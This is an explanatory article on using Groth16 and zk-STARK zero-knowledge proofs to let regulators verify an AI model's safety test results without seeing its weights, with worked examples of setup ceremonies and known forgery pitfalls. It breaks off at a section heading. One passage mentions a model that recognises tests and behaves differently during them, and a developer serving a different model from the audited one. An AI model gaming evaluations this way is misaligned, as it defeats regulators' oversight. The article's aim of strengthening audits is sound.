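# Trusted-setup and transparent proof systems for AI and regulatory verification: Groth16 and zk-STARKs compared

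## Proving a safety claim with a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have worked on such proofs since the 1980s, and most still run on blockchains. They could also be used in AI regulation. A regulator may want to know whether a language model meets a safety requirement when the developer refuses to hand over the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The LexTech Institute, a Swiss law-and-technology group, points out that without direct access, the regulator has to rely on the developer's word. A zero-knowledge proof would let the regulator check the developer's claim without seeing the weights.

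Groth16 and zk-STARKs illustrate the main choice a designer faces, between small proofs and a setup that doesn't depend on a secret. The cryptographer Jens Groth published Groth16 in 2016. Its proofs take up only a couple of hundred bytes, but somebody has to compute its public parameters from a secret, and anyone who learns that secret can prove false claims. Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues introduced zk-STARKs in 2018. These need no such secret, but their proofs take up tens or hundreds of kilobytes.

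### A developer, a regulator and 10,000 prompts

Suppose the regulator tests a model with 10,000 prompts, each designed to elicit a harmful answer, and allows at most 100 harmful answers (1%). A published grading program classifies each answer as harmful or not. The regulator keeps the prompts confidential so that nobody can train a model to pass the test.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains, a commitment must be hiding, so that it leaks nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the developer cannot later open it to different weights. After the developer has committed, the regulator sends it the prompts and publishes a commitment to them as well. The developer runs the model, grades the answers, counts the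 harmful ones and produces a proof that the count is at most 100. The regulator can check the proof, as can a court or a foreign authority that has seen neither the weights nor the prompts.

(Language models usually pick their words partly at random. The rule has to fix that randomness in advance, or the developer could rerun the test until a lucky draw came up.)

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that follows the same order as the example, in which the provider first commits to training data and weights and auditors then choose what to compute over them. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proved benchmark results for small models whose weights stayed private, and compared ways of packaging those results. A developer can publish one proof per test item, which lets outsiders calculate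 any score they like but exposes every output, and a competitor could train a copycat model on those outputs. Alternatively, the developer can calculate the score inside the proof and publish only the score, as in the example.

The developer here is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. The statement is the public claim, and the witness is the private data that makes it true. ZKProof (2018), a standards effort for the field, puts this in terms of a relation *R*, a set of permissible pairs (*x*, *w*), where the statement about *x* is true if some witness *w* pairs with it. In the example, *x* consists of the two commitments, *c*<sub>W</sub> and *c*<sub>T</sub>, and the limit of 100. The witness *w* consists of the weights *W*, the test *T* and the random numbers that went into the commitments. The pair belongs to *R* if three things hold:

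- *c*<sub>W</sub> is a commitment to *W*, and *c*<sub>T</sub> is a commitment to *T*;
- running the model with weights *W* on the prompts in *T*, and grading the answers, gives the flags *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>10,000</sub>, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless;
- *b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>10,000</sub> ≤ 100.

### Turning the claim into equations

Proof systems of this kind work on equations over a finite field rather than on programs directly. A finite field is a number system with finitely many members in which one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. The simplest ones consist of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, for some prime *p*, with results wrapping round at *p* like the hours on a clock. If *p* is 7, then 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1. Real systems use far bigger primes, some 77 digits long.

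The circuit is the whole computation written as additions and multiplications in such a field. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), who designed an auditing framework around zero-knowledge proofs, state in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that any computable function can be written this way. The third condition above is an example. The equation *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 forces each flag to be 0 or 1. To show that the flags add up to at most 100, the prover computes *d* = 100 − (*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>10,000</sub>) and writes *d* with seven binary digits, each of which must satisfy the same equation. Seven binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 127. With 101 harmful answers, *d* would be −1, which in the field is *p* − 1. That number is far too large for seven binary digits, so the equations would have no solution.

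Running the model takes up nearly all of the circuit. Much of a neural network's computation is already multiplication and addition. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that for the other steps, the prover typically shows that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table.

The regulator doesn't want to check this vast number of equations one at a time, so Groth16 and zk-STARKs both turn the circuit's equations into a claim about polynomials. A polynomial is an expression such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5, and its degree is the highest power of *x* in it. Two different polynomials of degree at most *n* can agree at no more than *n* points. So if the degree is about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) and the field has 2<sup>128</sup> members, two different polynomials agree at a randomly chosen point with a probability of at most one in 2<sup>108</sup>. A single false equation makes the claim false at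 almost every point, so a check at random points will almost certainly expose it.

The prover must not be able to adjust those polynomials after learning where they will be checked, and the two systems prevent this in different ways. zk-STARKs use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits, that looks random. Anyone can compute it, but finding two inputs with the same output should be infeasible. For example, a hash of the weights together with a random number makes a good commitment. In the running example, the circuit has to recompute such hashes for both the weights and the prompts. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) described this arrangement for image models, with a hash function chosen to need few equations.

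Groth16 uses an elliptic-curve group. Its members are the points that solve an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + 3 over a finite field, plus one extra point that acts as zero, and a fixed rule "adds" any two of them to give a third. Adding *s* copies of a point *G* gives the point *sG*. Computers can do this quickly even when *s* is huge, but on a well-chosen curve no ordinary computer can feasibly recover *s* from *sG*, so the point hides the number. Some arithmetic on hidden numbers is still possible, since *sG* + *tG* = (*s* + *t*)*G*, and Groth16 depends on this.

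Cryptographers quantify "cannot feasibly" with a security level, which measures in bits how much work the best known attack takes. At 128 bits the attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, and each extra bit doubles the work. Dropping from 128 bits to 100 cuts the work by a factor of about 270 million, though the attack still takes a huge amount of computation. Because the level depends on the best known attack, the discovery of a better one can lower it even if the system hasn't changed.

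### What the regulator and the developer each get

Completeness means that an honest developer with a compliant model can always produce a proof that passes. The regulator cares more about soundness, which means that a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which develops proofs about the training of language models, explains that when the statement concerns committed weights, soundness prevents the developer from swapping in other weights, altering the declared architecture, or claiming a score that the committed model does not reach.

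A hash reduces gigabytes of weights to 256 bits, so in principle countless other sets of weights share the same hash, and some of them might pass the test. The statement "there exist weights with this hash that pass" could therefore be true even of a dangerous model. Proof systems for auditing aim for a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which Luck and colleagues define to mean that if the verifier accepts, the prover must possess a valid witness. Because the developer has no feasible way to find other weights with the same hash, the proof has to be about the real ones.

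Zero knowledge protects the developer because the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The regulator learns that the rate is at most 1%, but not whether it is 0.2% or 0.9%. Zero knowledge doesn't hide what the statement and the circuit reveal, though. In the system of South and colleagues, the circuit reveals the general type of the model, such as whether it is a transformer.

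Succinctness and non-interactivity also make the proof practical. A proof is succinct if it is short and quick to check even when the computation is huge. Scaramuzza and colleagues use a definition that bounds both the proof's size and the verifier's time by a polynomial in λ + |*x*| + log |*C*|, where λ is the security parameter (128, say), |*x*| the length of the public input and |*C*| the size of the computation. Because of the logarithm, doubling the size of the model barely changes the regulator's work. A proof is non-interactive if it is a single message that anybody can check later without questioning the prover. A proof system with both properties and knowledge soundness is a SNARK, a "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge".

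### Why there have to be shared parameters

A proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient program, called the simulator, can produce something indistinguishable from it without having the witness. The regulator therefore learns nothing from the real proof that it could not have learned by running the simulator itself.

Suppose the proof is a single message and the two parties share nothing beforehand. For a true statement, the simulator's fake message must pass the regulator's check, or the regulator could tell it apart from a real proof. But the developer can also run the simulator on a false statement. If that fake passes, the proof system is not sound. If it fails, anyone can find out whether a statement is true without a prover, by running the simulator and checking its output. So for any statement that is hard to settle without the witness, a single message cannot be both sound and zero-knowledge.

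An interactive proof can convince the verifier even though a simulator could fabricate its transcript. The simulator chooses the questions first, while a real prover has to answer questions it can't predict. Because the transcript could have been fabricated, it convinces only the verifier who asked the questions, so it is no use to a regulator who may need to show the evidence in court.

Manuel Blum, Paul Feldman and Silvio Micali found the other solution in the 1980s. *Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge* (Blum, De Santis and colleagues, 1990) illustrates it with two mathematicians who toss coins together and record the results before one of them leaves on a long journey. The traveller can then prove new theorems by postcard, without needing a reply, because both hold the same record. This record is a reference string, a set of public parameters that the prover and verifier share before anyone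 makes a proof. It solves the problem because the simulator can make up the string and the proof together, whereas a real prover must use the string as given. Blum and colleagues stress that the bits must be well mixed but need not be secret, so the traveller can know every toss in advance.

It therefore matters a great deal who could have chosen the string. If it came from public coin tosses, nobody could have. A modern transparent system gets much the same effect from a hash function, whose outputs replace the verifier's random questions. *Universally Composable SNARKs with Transparent Setup without Programmable Random Oracle* describes this as treating the hash function as a public random function. Security proofs of this kind often let an imaginary simulator choose the function's outputs, but no real party can do so, because everybody runs the same published function. The regulator can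 recompute every parameter and compare the results.

Groth16's reference string is a list of elliptic-curve points that somebody computed from secret random numbers, called the setup secret. The regulator can see the points but can't recompute them without the secret. Anyone who has the secret actually holds the simulator's privilege. Ethereum IPTF, which publishes guidance on privacy designs for the Ethereum blockchain, says in its threat model that a compromised setup allows proofs of false statements. The regulator can't tell from the string whether the person who made it destroyed the secret or kept a copy, because the string is the same either way.

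### What a perfect proof leaves open

If the setup was clean and the mathematics holds, the regulator now knows that the committed model gave at most 100 harmful answers to the committed prompts, according to the published grader. This result falls far short of showing that the model is safe, and using a different proof system would not change that.

The test may have been a poor one. Because of chance, 100 harmful answers to 10,000 randomly drawn prompts are compatible with an underlying rate from about 0.8% to 1.2%. An average can also hide a concentration, as when all 100 harmful answers concern one kind of weapon. Luck and colleagues show that a result certified on a fixed test set need not hold on fresh data, which is why the test must be independent of the model and why the developer in the example commits before seeing the prompts. Even so, a model could have learned to recognise tests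 and behave differently during them. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software did this in emissions testing. A proof about such a model would still be valid. Someone also has to judge whether "at most 1% by this grader" is what the law requires.

The inputs to a proof also have to be genuine. In *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (2026), the Cambridge computer scientist Martin Kleppmann responds to the objection that cryptography can only relate one number to another. He proposes using data that somebody has vouched for, such as signed sensor readings or authenticated bank records. In the running example, the regulator knows the prompts are genuine because it made the commitment to them. A foreign authority doesn't know this and needs at least the regulator's signature on that commitment. A claim about training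 data or computing hours would depend much more on outside attestation, because the developer supplies those records.

Last, a developer can keep proving things about the audited model while serving the public a different one, which Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. A small gap can also arise innocently, because the circuit uses rounded whole-number arithmetic and the deployed model usually does not, so a few borderline answers may differ. To catch a deliberate swap, South and colleagues propose that users or auditors challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the committed hash. Random challenges give only a probabilistic assurance, but they take far less computation than proving every answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype, FlashProve, that makes such proofs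 for large models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that its overhead per GPU is still about 72 times ordinary use, so for now a regulator would probably have to rely on spot checks.

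## How Groth16 works and what its setup secret is

A regulator checks a Groth16 proof by evaluating one equation on three curve points, regardless of the size of the developer's circuit. Groth (2016) achieved this in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* by turning the circuit into one equation between polynomials and testing it at a single point that nobody knows. The setup has to generate that point and then delete it. The steps are the same for a two-gate circuit as for one that runs a language model, so a two-gate example is enough to show them all.

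### From two gates to one polynomial equation

Suppose a prover claims to know a number *x* with *x*<sup>4</sup> = 81. The circuit computes the fourth power with two multiplication gates, *x* · *x* = *y* and *y* · *y* = *z*. The statement is that *z* = 81, and the witness is *x* = 3 and *y* = 9. (Nobody needs a cryptographic proof of this, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. A real system does the same arithmetic in a finite field.)

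Groth16 requires every equation to have the same form, in which one weighted sum of the variables multiplied by another equals a third. Cryptographers call a list of such equations a rank-1 constraint system, or R1CS. Additions fit inside the sums, so only multiplications add to the size of the circuit. One variable always equals 1, which lets the equations contain constants. The rule *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, which kept each flag at 0 or 1 in the regulator's test, already has this form.

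Now label the gates *X* = 1 and *X* = 2, and draw a polynomial through the values at each gate. The left inputs are 3 and 9, and the line through them is *u* = 6*X* − 3. The right inputs are the same, so *v* = 6*X* − 3 as well. The outputs are 9 and 81, which gives *w* = 72*X* − 63. Both gates are correct exactly when *uv* − *w* is zero at *X* = 1 and at *X* = 2, and a polynomial is zero at both places exactly when (*X* − 1)(*X* − 2) divides it. Here it does:

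*uv* − *w* = (6*X* − 3)² − (72*X* − 63) = 36*X*² − 108*X* + 72 = 36(*X* − 1)(*X* − 2)

Call the divisor *t* and the quotient *h*, so that *uv* = *w* + *ht*, with *h* = 36. If the prover keeps *x* = 3 and *y* = 9 but claims that *z* = 80, the output line becomes *w* = 71*X* − 62, and the division no longer comes out even:

*uv* − *w* = 36*X*² − 107*X* + 71 = 36(*X* − 1)(*X* − 2) + (*X* − 1)

The remainder *X* − 1 is 0 at the first gate, which is still correct, and 1 at the second, where 9 · 9 exceeds 80 by 1. With *n* gates, *t* has *n* factors and *h* has degree at most *n* − 2, but there is still only one division to check. Groth took this reformulation, called a quadratic arithmetic program, from earlier work by Gennaro, Gentry, Parno and Raykova.

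The polynomials can also be split by variable. Since *x* enters only the first gate and *y* only the second, *u* = *x*(2 − *X*) + *y*(*X* − 1), and similarly *w* = *y*(2 − *X*) + *z*(*X* − 1). The expressions 2 − *X* and *X* − 1 describe the circuit's wiring and are the same for every proof, while the numbers 3, 9 and 81 belong to one particular claim. A setup can therefore process the wiring before anyone chooses a claim to prove.

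### Testing the equation at a hidden point

Comparing the polynomials in full would take as long as checking every gate, so Groth16 compares them at one random value, τ. For example, if τ = 5, then *u* = *v* = 27, *w* = 297, *h* = 36 and *t* = 12, and 27 · 27 = 729 = 297 + 36 · 12.

A false equation would fail at nearly every τ, but a prover that knows τ in advance can cheat. For the false claim *z* = 80, the value of *w* at τ = 5 is 293, so the prover needs *h* · 12 to equal 436. It can use *h* = 36 + 1/3, since 1/3 is an element of the finite field. Without τ, the prover would need an *h* that works at every point, and none exists because the division leaves a remainder.

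So the setup publishes τ only in hidden form, as the curve points *G*, τ*G*, τ²*G* and so on. The prover can still evaluate a polynomial at τ. For example, it computes (6τ − 3)*G* by subtracting three copies of *G* from six copies of τ*G*, without learning anything about τ. *Groth16, Intuitively*, by the security firm zkSecurity, describes the hidden test point as one of the main reasons for the system's efficiency, because the setup can fix the point before any proof exists. In a system that tests at a visible point, someone must choose the point after the prover has committed to its polynomials, and the proof must then include their values at that point and evidence that those values are correct.

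Hidden numbers are easy to add but not to multiply, and the test contains the product *u*(τ)*v*(τ). This is what pairings are for. A pairing *e* takes a point from one elliptic-curve group, with base point *G*, and a point from a second group, with base point *H*, and produces an element of a third group, the target group. Its defining property is

*e*(*aG*, *bH*) = *e*(*G*, *H*)<sup>*ab*</sup>

The verifier can thus check whether *ab* = *cd* from the four points alone, by comparing *e*(*aG*, *bH*) with *e*(*cG*, *dH*). Multiplying two elements of the target group adds their hidden exponents, so the verifier can also check sums of products. It can check only one layer of multiplication, because the result of a pairing lies in the target group and cannot go into another pairing. One layer is enough because the conversion to polynomials reduced the circuit to one. Only special curves allow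 efficient pairings, and Groth16 deployments mostly use one called BN254.

### What each of the five secret numbers prevents

Hiding τ is not enough to prevent false proofs. RareSkills' *Groth16 Explained*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that a prover could pick any two numbers *a* and *b*, set *c* = *ab*, and send *aG*, *bH* and *cG*. The product would be correct even though the numbers have nothing to do with the circuit. Groth's setup uses four more secret numbers, α, β, γ and δ, to prevent such forgeries.

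The numbers α and β tie the prover's points to the circuit and to each other. The prover now has to send points that hide *A* = α + *u*(τ) and *B* = β + *v*(τ). Multiplying these out and replacing *uv* with *w* + *ht* gives

*AB* = αβ + [β*u*(τ) + α*v*(τ) + *w*(τ)] + *h*(τ)*t*(τ)

The prover cannot compute α*v*(τ)*G* by itself, because that would require multiplying two hidden numbers and getting a result in the first group. The setup therefore supplies a bundle for each variable, which is a single point covering every place where the variable occurs. The bundle for *y* hides β(τ − 1) + α(τ − 1) + (2 − τ), because *y* is the left input, the right input and the output of various gates. When the prover multiplies this bundle by 9, the same 9 goes into all three places. If it had used 10 for *y* in *A*, the β terms on the two sides would not match, and it has no separate α and β pieces to correct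 the difference.

Even so, the prover could misuse the bundle for *z*. The verifier is supposed to compute the public part of the bracket from the claimed value of *z*, and the prover supplies the rest. A prover with a valid proof for *z* = 81 could claim *z* = 80 and add one extra copy of *z*'s bundle to its own part. The total would be the same, and the verifier would accept that 3<sup>4</sup> = 80. In the regulator's case, the public values include the commitment to the weights, so the same trick would let a developer attach a proof about one model to the commitment for another.

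To stop this, the setup divides the public bundles by γ and everything meant for the prover's part by δ. The verifier then multiplies each part by the number it was divided by. A public bundle placed in the prover's part would end up multiplied by δ/γ, and nothing in the equation cancels that factor.

δ also protects the division test. The remainder τ − 1 from the false claim is easy to assemble from τ*G* and *G*, and a prover would love to add it to its part to make up the difference. But it would need (τ − 1)/δ, and the setup publishes multiples of *t*(τ) in that form, never the remainder by itself.

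The table lists everything the setup publishes for the two-gate circuit. The last column uses the toy values τ = 5, α = 2, β = 4, γ = 6 and δ = 9, but real secrets are random numbers of about 77 digits.

| Points the setup publishes | Number hidden in each point | Toy value |
|---|---|---|
| First group: powers of τ | 1, τ | 1, 5 |
| First group: secrets on their own | α, β, δ | 2, 4, 9 |
| First group: bundle for *z* (public) | (τ − 1)/γ | 2/3 |
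| First group: bundle for *x* | (α + β)(2 − τ)/δ | −2 |
| First group: bundle for *y* | [(α + β)(τ − 1) + (2 − τ)]/δ | 7/3 |
| First group: the divisor *t* | (τ − 1)(τ − 2)/δ | 4/3 |
| Second group | 1, τ, β, γ, δ | 1, 5, 4, 6, 9 |

(There is also a bundle for the constant 1, but it hides zero here because neither gate uses a constant.)

These points are the reference string. The five numbers τ, α, β, γ and δ are the setup secret, and whoever runs the setup must destroy them. Several parties usually generate the string together in a ceremony, so that none of them ever holds the numbers.

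### The proof and the check

The prover assembles three points. For *A* it adds α*G*, six copies of τ*G* and minus three copies of *G*, which hides 2 + 30 − 3 = 29. It builds *B* in the same way in the second group, and gets 4 + 30 − 3 = 31. For *C* it takes 3 times the bundle for *x*, 9 times the bundle for *y* and 36 times the divisor point, which gives −6 + 21 + 48 = 63. The proof is (*A*, *B*, *C*), and the verifier accepts it if

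*e*(*A*, *B*) = *e*(α, β) · *e*(vk<sub>x</sub>, γ) · *e*(*C*, δ)

Here the Greek letters stand for the published points, not for the secret numbers. In terms of the hidden numbers, the check reads 29 · 31 = 2 · 4 + 54 · 6 + 63 · 9, and both sides are 899. Each term has its own job:

- *e*(*A*, *B*) is the prover's product. It contains the two sides of every multiplication in the circuit, rolled into one.
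- *e*(α, β) is a constant. It forces α into *A* and β into *B*, without which the bundles would not balance.
- *e*(vk<sub>x</sub>, γ) brings in the statement. The verifier computes vk<sub>x</sub> from the public values, as a fixed point plus each public value times its bundle. In the example it is 81 · 2/3 = 54. A proof for *z* = 81 therefore fails if anyone presents it with *z* = 80.
- *e*(*C*, δ) accounts for everything private, namely the witness's share of the bundles and the quotient *h*.

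In this form, the proof would still let anyone who guesses the witness confirm the guess, because the prover's points depend only on the witness and can be rebuilt from it. RareSkills gives the example of a secret vote with two yes-or-no inputs, where an attacker needs to try only four combinations. To prevent this, the prover picks two fresh random numbers, *r* and *s*, and adds *r*δ to *A* and *s*δ to *B*. The prover then adds *sA* + *rB* − *rs*δ to *C*, using the new *A* and *B*, to keep the equation balanced. With *r* = 1 and *s* = 2, the proof (29, 31, 63) becomes (38, 49, 170), and 38 · 49 = 1,862 = 8 + 324 + 1,530. Every choice of *r* and *s* gives another valid proof of the same claim.

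Anyone who has a Groth16 proof can make a second proof from it. RareSkills shows that flipping the signs of *A* and *B* leaves their pairing unchanged, since (−1)(−1) = 1. *Another Look at Extraction and Randomization of Groth's zk-SNARK* establishes that people can re-randomise a Groth16 proof but can't change the statement it proves. Two different proofs therefore don't show that a prover established something twice, so a regulator who wants to count audits has to count statements rather than proofs.

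### Why three points are enough

The proof has three points for both the two-gate circuit and a language model. A larger circuit gives the prover more points to add up, but their sum is still one point. The verifier's test has one product, which needs one point on each side, *A* and *B*. All the other private terms are multiplied by the same δ, so the prover can merge them into a third point, *C*.

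The reference string and the prover's work grow with the circuit. For *n* multiplication gates and *m* variables, the string has *m* + 2*n* + 3 points in the first group and *n* + 3 in the second, or 10 and 5 in the example. A million gates and a million variables require about four million points. The verifier can ignore nearly all of them, because its verification key contains only the points for α, β, γ and δ and the bundles for the public values. The key's length therefore depends on the statement, not the circuit. If the regulator's statement consists of three field elements (two commitments and the limit of 100), the key needs four bundles, one for each element and one for the constant. The verifier can also compute *e*(α, β) once and reuse the result, which leaves three pairings per proof. The best comparable design that Groth lists needed eight points per proof and twelve pairings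 to verify it.

Groth showed that a proof of this kind cannot consist of a single point. If all of a proof's points lay in one group, as a single point would, the verifier could never pair one with another, so its test would be linear in the proof. Somebody without a witness could then tell true statements from false ones by solving linear equations, which is supposed to be infeasible. Groth left open whether two points could suffice on the kind of curve that people use in practice. Lipmaa (2024), in *Polymath*, argues that counting points is the wrong measure, because points in the second group take up more space. Polymath replaces the second-group point with a first-group point and a field element. Its proofs are somewhat shorter than Groth16's, but its reference string is longer and its prover is slower.

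### Why each circuit needs its own setup

The bundles depend on the circuit's wiring. The one for *y* contains τ − 1 and 2 − τ because of the gates that *y* touches. If a designer adds or reconnects a gate, the bundles change, and computing the new ones and dividing them by γ and δ requires either the secret numbers or a new ceremony.

*Snarky Ceremonies*, by Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, divides the string into a universal component, which doesn't depend on the circuit, and a specialised component for one circuit. The universal component consists of powers of τ and their multiples by α and β, and many projects can share it, up to some maximum circuit size. The bundles with δ in them belong to the specialised component, so each project has to produce its own.

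In the regulator's circuit, the weights, the prompts and the limit of 100 are inputs, so the developer can retrain the model and prove its new score with the same reference string. A different architecture, a different grading program, a longer test or a different rounding method changes the circuit and requires a new setup. zkSecurity notes that a bug fix does too. Model architectures change often, so repeated setups are a heavier burden for AI audits than for a payment system whose rules stay the same for years.

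The verifier also uses the verification key in place of the circuit. A regulator who has only the key can't tell from its handful of points whether the circuit graded 10,000 answers or ten. Someone has to check separately that the key was generated from the circuit the rules describe.

### What Groth proved

Groth proves that honest proofs always pass, that the system has perfect zero knowledge, and that it has knowledge soundness against provers that perform a limited number of "generic" group operations.

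Zero knowledge doesn't depend on any assumption about elliptic curves. Because *r* and *s* are random, *A* and *B* are uniformly random, and only one *C* then passes the check. A simulator that holds the setup secret can pick *A* and *B* at random and solve for *C* without a witness. The result has exactly the same distribution as a real proof. A future attack on the curve would therefore not extract a model's weights from old proofs, although it might break the commitments in the statement if those use weaker mathematics. A dishonest setup endangers the regulator, but it wouldn't expose the weights. Kohlweiss and colleagues explain that zero knowledge holds for any reference string that passes a public consistency check, even if every participant in the ceremony cheated.

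Groth16's soundness proof assumes the generic group model, an idealisation in which an attacker can add points, pair them and test whether two are equal, but can't exploit their coordinates, because the model replaces these with random labels. Any point that such an attacker produces is a sum of multiples of the published points, and one can work out the multiples from the additions it made. Soundness against all such attackers can then be proved using algebra on these multiples.

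The algebra goes as follows, in a shortened version that Bloemen gives in *Groth16 Soundness Proof*. Write *A*, *B* and *C* as sums of published points with unknown multiples, and put them into the check. Both sides become expressions in τ, α, β, γ and δ. The attacker didn't know those numbers when it chose the multiples, so if the two sides agree at the secret values, they almost certainly agree as expressions, term by term. The right-hand side contains αβ, so *A* must contain α and *B* must contain β. It contains no β², so *A* can't contain β as well. The terms with a single β then show that the rest of *A* is a combination of the *u* polynomials, and the terms with a single α show that the rest of *B* is the same combination of the *v* polynomials. Finally, the terms with only τ in them say that *uv* = *w* + *ht*, which is the circuit's own equation. (*A* may also contain a multiple of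 δ, as an honest proof does, and *C* compensates for it.)

The security proof ends by extracting the witness from the multipliers the prover used. In the example, an honest prover multiplied the bundle for *x* by 3 and the bundle for *y* by 9, so the witness is 3 and 9. Anyone else whose proof passes must also have used multipliers that form a witness, as knowledge soundness requires.

Real attackers can look at coordinates, and the model doesn't cover attacks that use the structure of a particular curve, so the theorem doesn't establish how strong BN254 is. Groth acknowledges taking an "aggressive stance" here to keep proofs small. He dropped the extra points that some earlier designs included so that they could rely on a specific assumption about what a prover must know. Part of the justification is Gentry and Wichs's result that no succinct proof system of this type can rest on a standard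 "falsifiable" assumption, meaning one where an efficient test can confirm a break. Every SNARK therefore needs some stronger assumption or idealisation, which for zk-STARKs is the idealised hash function.

Groth made sure the theorem would still hold in the model if somebody discovered an efficient way to convert points of one group into points of the other, which would undo the separation between *A* and *B*.

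### What later work changed

Fuchsbauer, Kiltz and Loss proved soundness again in 2018 in a less restrictive setting, the algebraic group model. In this model the attacker sees real points, but for every point it outputs, it must supply a recipe for making that point from the ones it received. Kohlweiss and colleagues summarise the argument. If a proof passes and the two sides agree as expressions, the recipes contain a witness, as before. If they agree only at the secret values, then a hidden number *z* is a root of a known polynomial, and a computer can find its roots efficiently. A forger could therefore solve a version of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find *z* from *zG*, *z*²*G*, *z*³*G* and so on. This guarantee is better than Groth's because it ties forgery to a concrete problem that people can try to solve on the actual curve.

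A gap remained. Anyone can hash a string to a curve point without knowing a recipe for it, and the 2018 proof did not allow for that. Extending it to such attackers still seemed to be an open problem for Groth16 itself when Lipmaa, in *A Unified Framework for Non-Universal SNARKs*, closed the gap for a close variant. (Proofs in the older generic model had already covered hashing.)

Lipmaa's variant also has only two secret numbers instead of five. Bowe, Gabizon and Miers had already reduced the number to four. Lipmaa noticed that the simulator uses only two of Groth's five, suspected that the others were unnecessary, and replaced them with powers of a single secret. He chose the powers by exhaustive computer search so that terms that must stay separate in the proof would not merge. Having fewer secrets simplifies the security proof, but a leak would be just as serious.

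Errors in this kind of algebra have happened before. The paper behind the original Zcash cryptocurrency used an earlier proof system, and Kohlweiss and colleagues recall that a small slip in its description would have let an attacker create unlimited money without detection. Bloemen came across a similar trap when trying to save the verifier a pairing by publishing one additional point, hiding αβ/γ. With that point, anyone can "prove" any statement, even if nobody kept the setup secret. They add the point to vk<sub>x</sub> to get *A*, use the published γ point as *B* and leave *C* at zero.

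Bailey and Miller (2024), in *Formalizing Soundness Proofs of Linear PCP SNARKs*, used the proof-checking language Lean to check the soundness of Groth16 and five related systems in the algebraic group model. This verifies the algebra, but not the circuit, the software or how the setup was run.

Some implementations also depart from the paper by leaving γ at 1, so that the published γ point is just the base point *H*. RareSkills reports that Zcash's Sapling setup did this, and snarkjs, a popular toolkit, does the same. In a forum thread titled *Several implementations only randomize δ when using Groth16*, one participant recalls Groth saying that the paper randomises both numbers only because it makes security easier to prove. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the numbers' purpose of keeping public and private bundles apart, which requires only one unknown number. However,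 snarkjs also starts δ at 1 and relies on the last step of the setup to change it. If nobody performs that step, γ and δ are equal and soundness fails, as zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains. A forger then doesn't even need to know a secret.

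## Setup ceremonies

The step that moves δ away from 1 is the last part of a ceremony in which several people build the reference string in turn. Each person multiplies their own random numbers into the string, so every secret number is the product of everyone's shares. Recovering the setup secret requires all the shares, so nobody can recover it if just one participant picks their shares at random, tells nobody and destroys them, even if all the others conspire.

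### Three participants and three numbers

This example covers only the powers of τ. The string starts with τ = 1, so every point in it is *G*. Alice picks 2 and multiplies the first point by 2, the second by 2² and the third by 2³. Bob picks 3 and multiplies Alice's points by 3, 3² and 3³. Carol picks 5 and multiplies Bob's points by 5, 5² and 5³.

| After | Number hidden in τ*G* | In τ²*G* | In τ³*G* |
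|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice (2) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Bob (3) | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| Carol (5) | 30 | 900 | 27,000 |

Now τ is 30, and nobody had to see anyone else's number. If Alice and Carol conspire, they know that τ is 10 times Bob's number, and they can divide the final point by 10 to get 3*G*. In a real ceremony, Bob's number would have 77 digits, and they could not recover it from that point.

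Timing also makes a ceremony harder to attack. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau point out in *SoK*, a survey of about 40 ceremonies, that corrupting a participant achieves nothing once that person has deleted their share. An attacker therefore has to reach every participant before that participant deletes their share.

### Checking each contribution

Carol goes last, so she could ignore Bob's file and publish 7*G*, 49*G* and 343*G* instead. She would then know that τ is 7. *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) warns that in a chain of multiplications with no added checks, nobody could tell that a participant had discarded the earlier contributions.

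Each participant therefore publishes some evidence with the new file, and anyone can check it with pairings:

- The points must hide successive powers of one number. For Carol's honest file, the pairings confirm that 900 · 1 = 30 · 30 and 27,000 · 1 = 900 · 30.
- The file must build on the previous one. Carol publishes 5*H*, and a pairing confirms that 30 · 1 = 6 · 5, where the 6 comes from Bob's file.
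- Carol must know her own number. A hash function turns her message into a curve point *R*, and she returns 5*R*, which she could not compute without knowing the 5.
- The number must not be zero, which would wipe out everybody's work.

Carol's fake file passes the first check, since 49 = 7 · 7. But to link it to Bob's file, she would have to prove that she knows 7/6, which she can't calculate without knowing that Bob's file hides a 6.

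Kohlweiss and colleagues found that the original security argument for the third check was too weak because it covered only attackers limited to querying the hash function. A real participant also sees other people's evidence and all the points in the string. They proved that a slightly simpler version of the check is secure against this stronger attacker.

The checks also catch accidents. In a ceremony that Zcash, a cryptocurrency with hidden payments, began in 2017, one file arrived with the wrong hash and a point that did not lie on the curve. Its contributor, str4d, reports in *Powers of Tau Operational Writeup* that the USB stick used to carry the file had the same damage. Either the copying had gone wrong or somebody had compromised the machine.

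### The two phases

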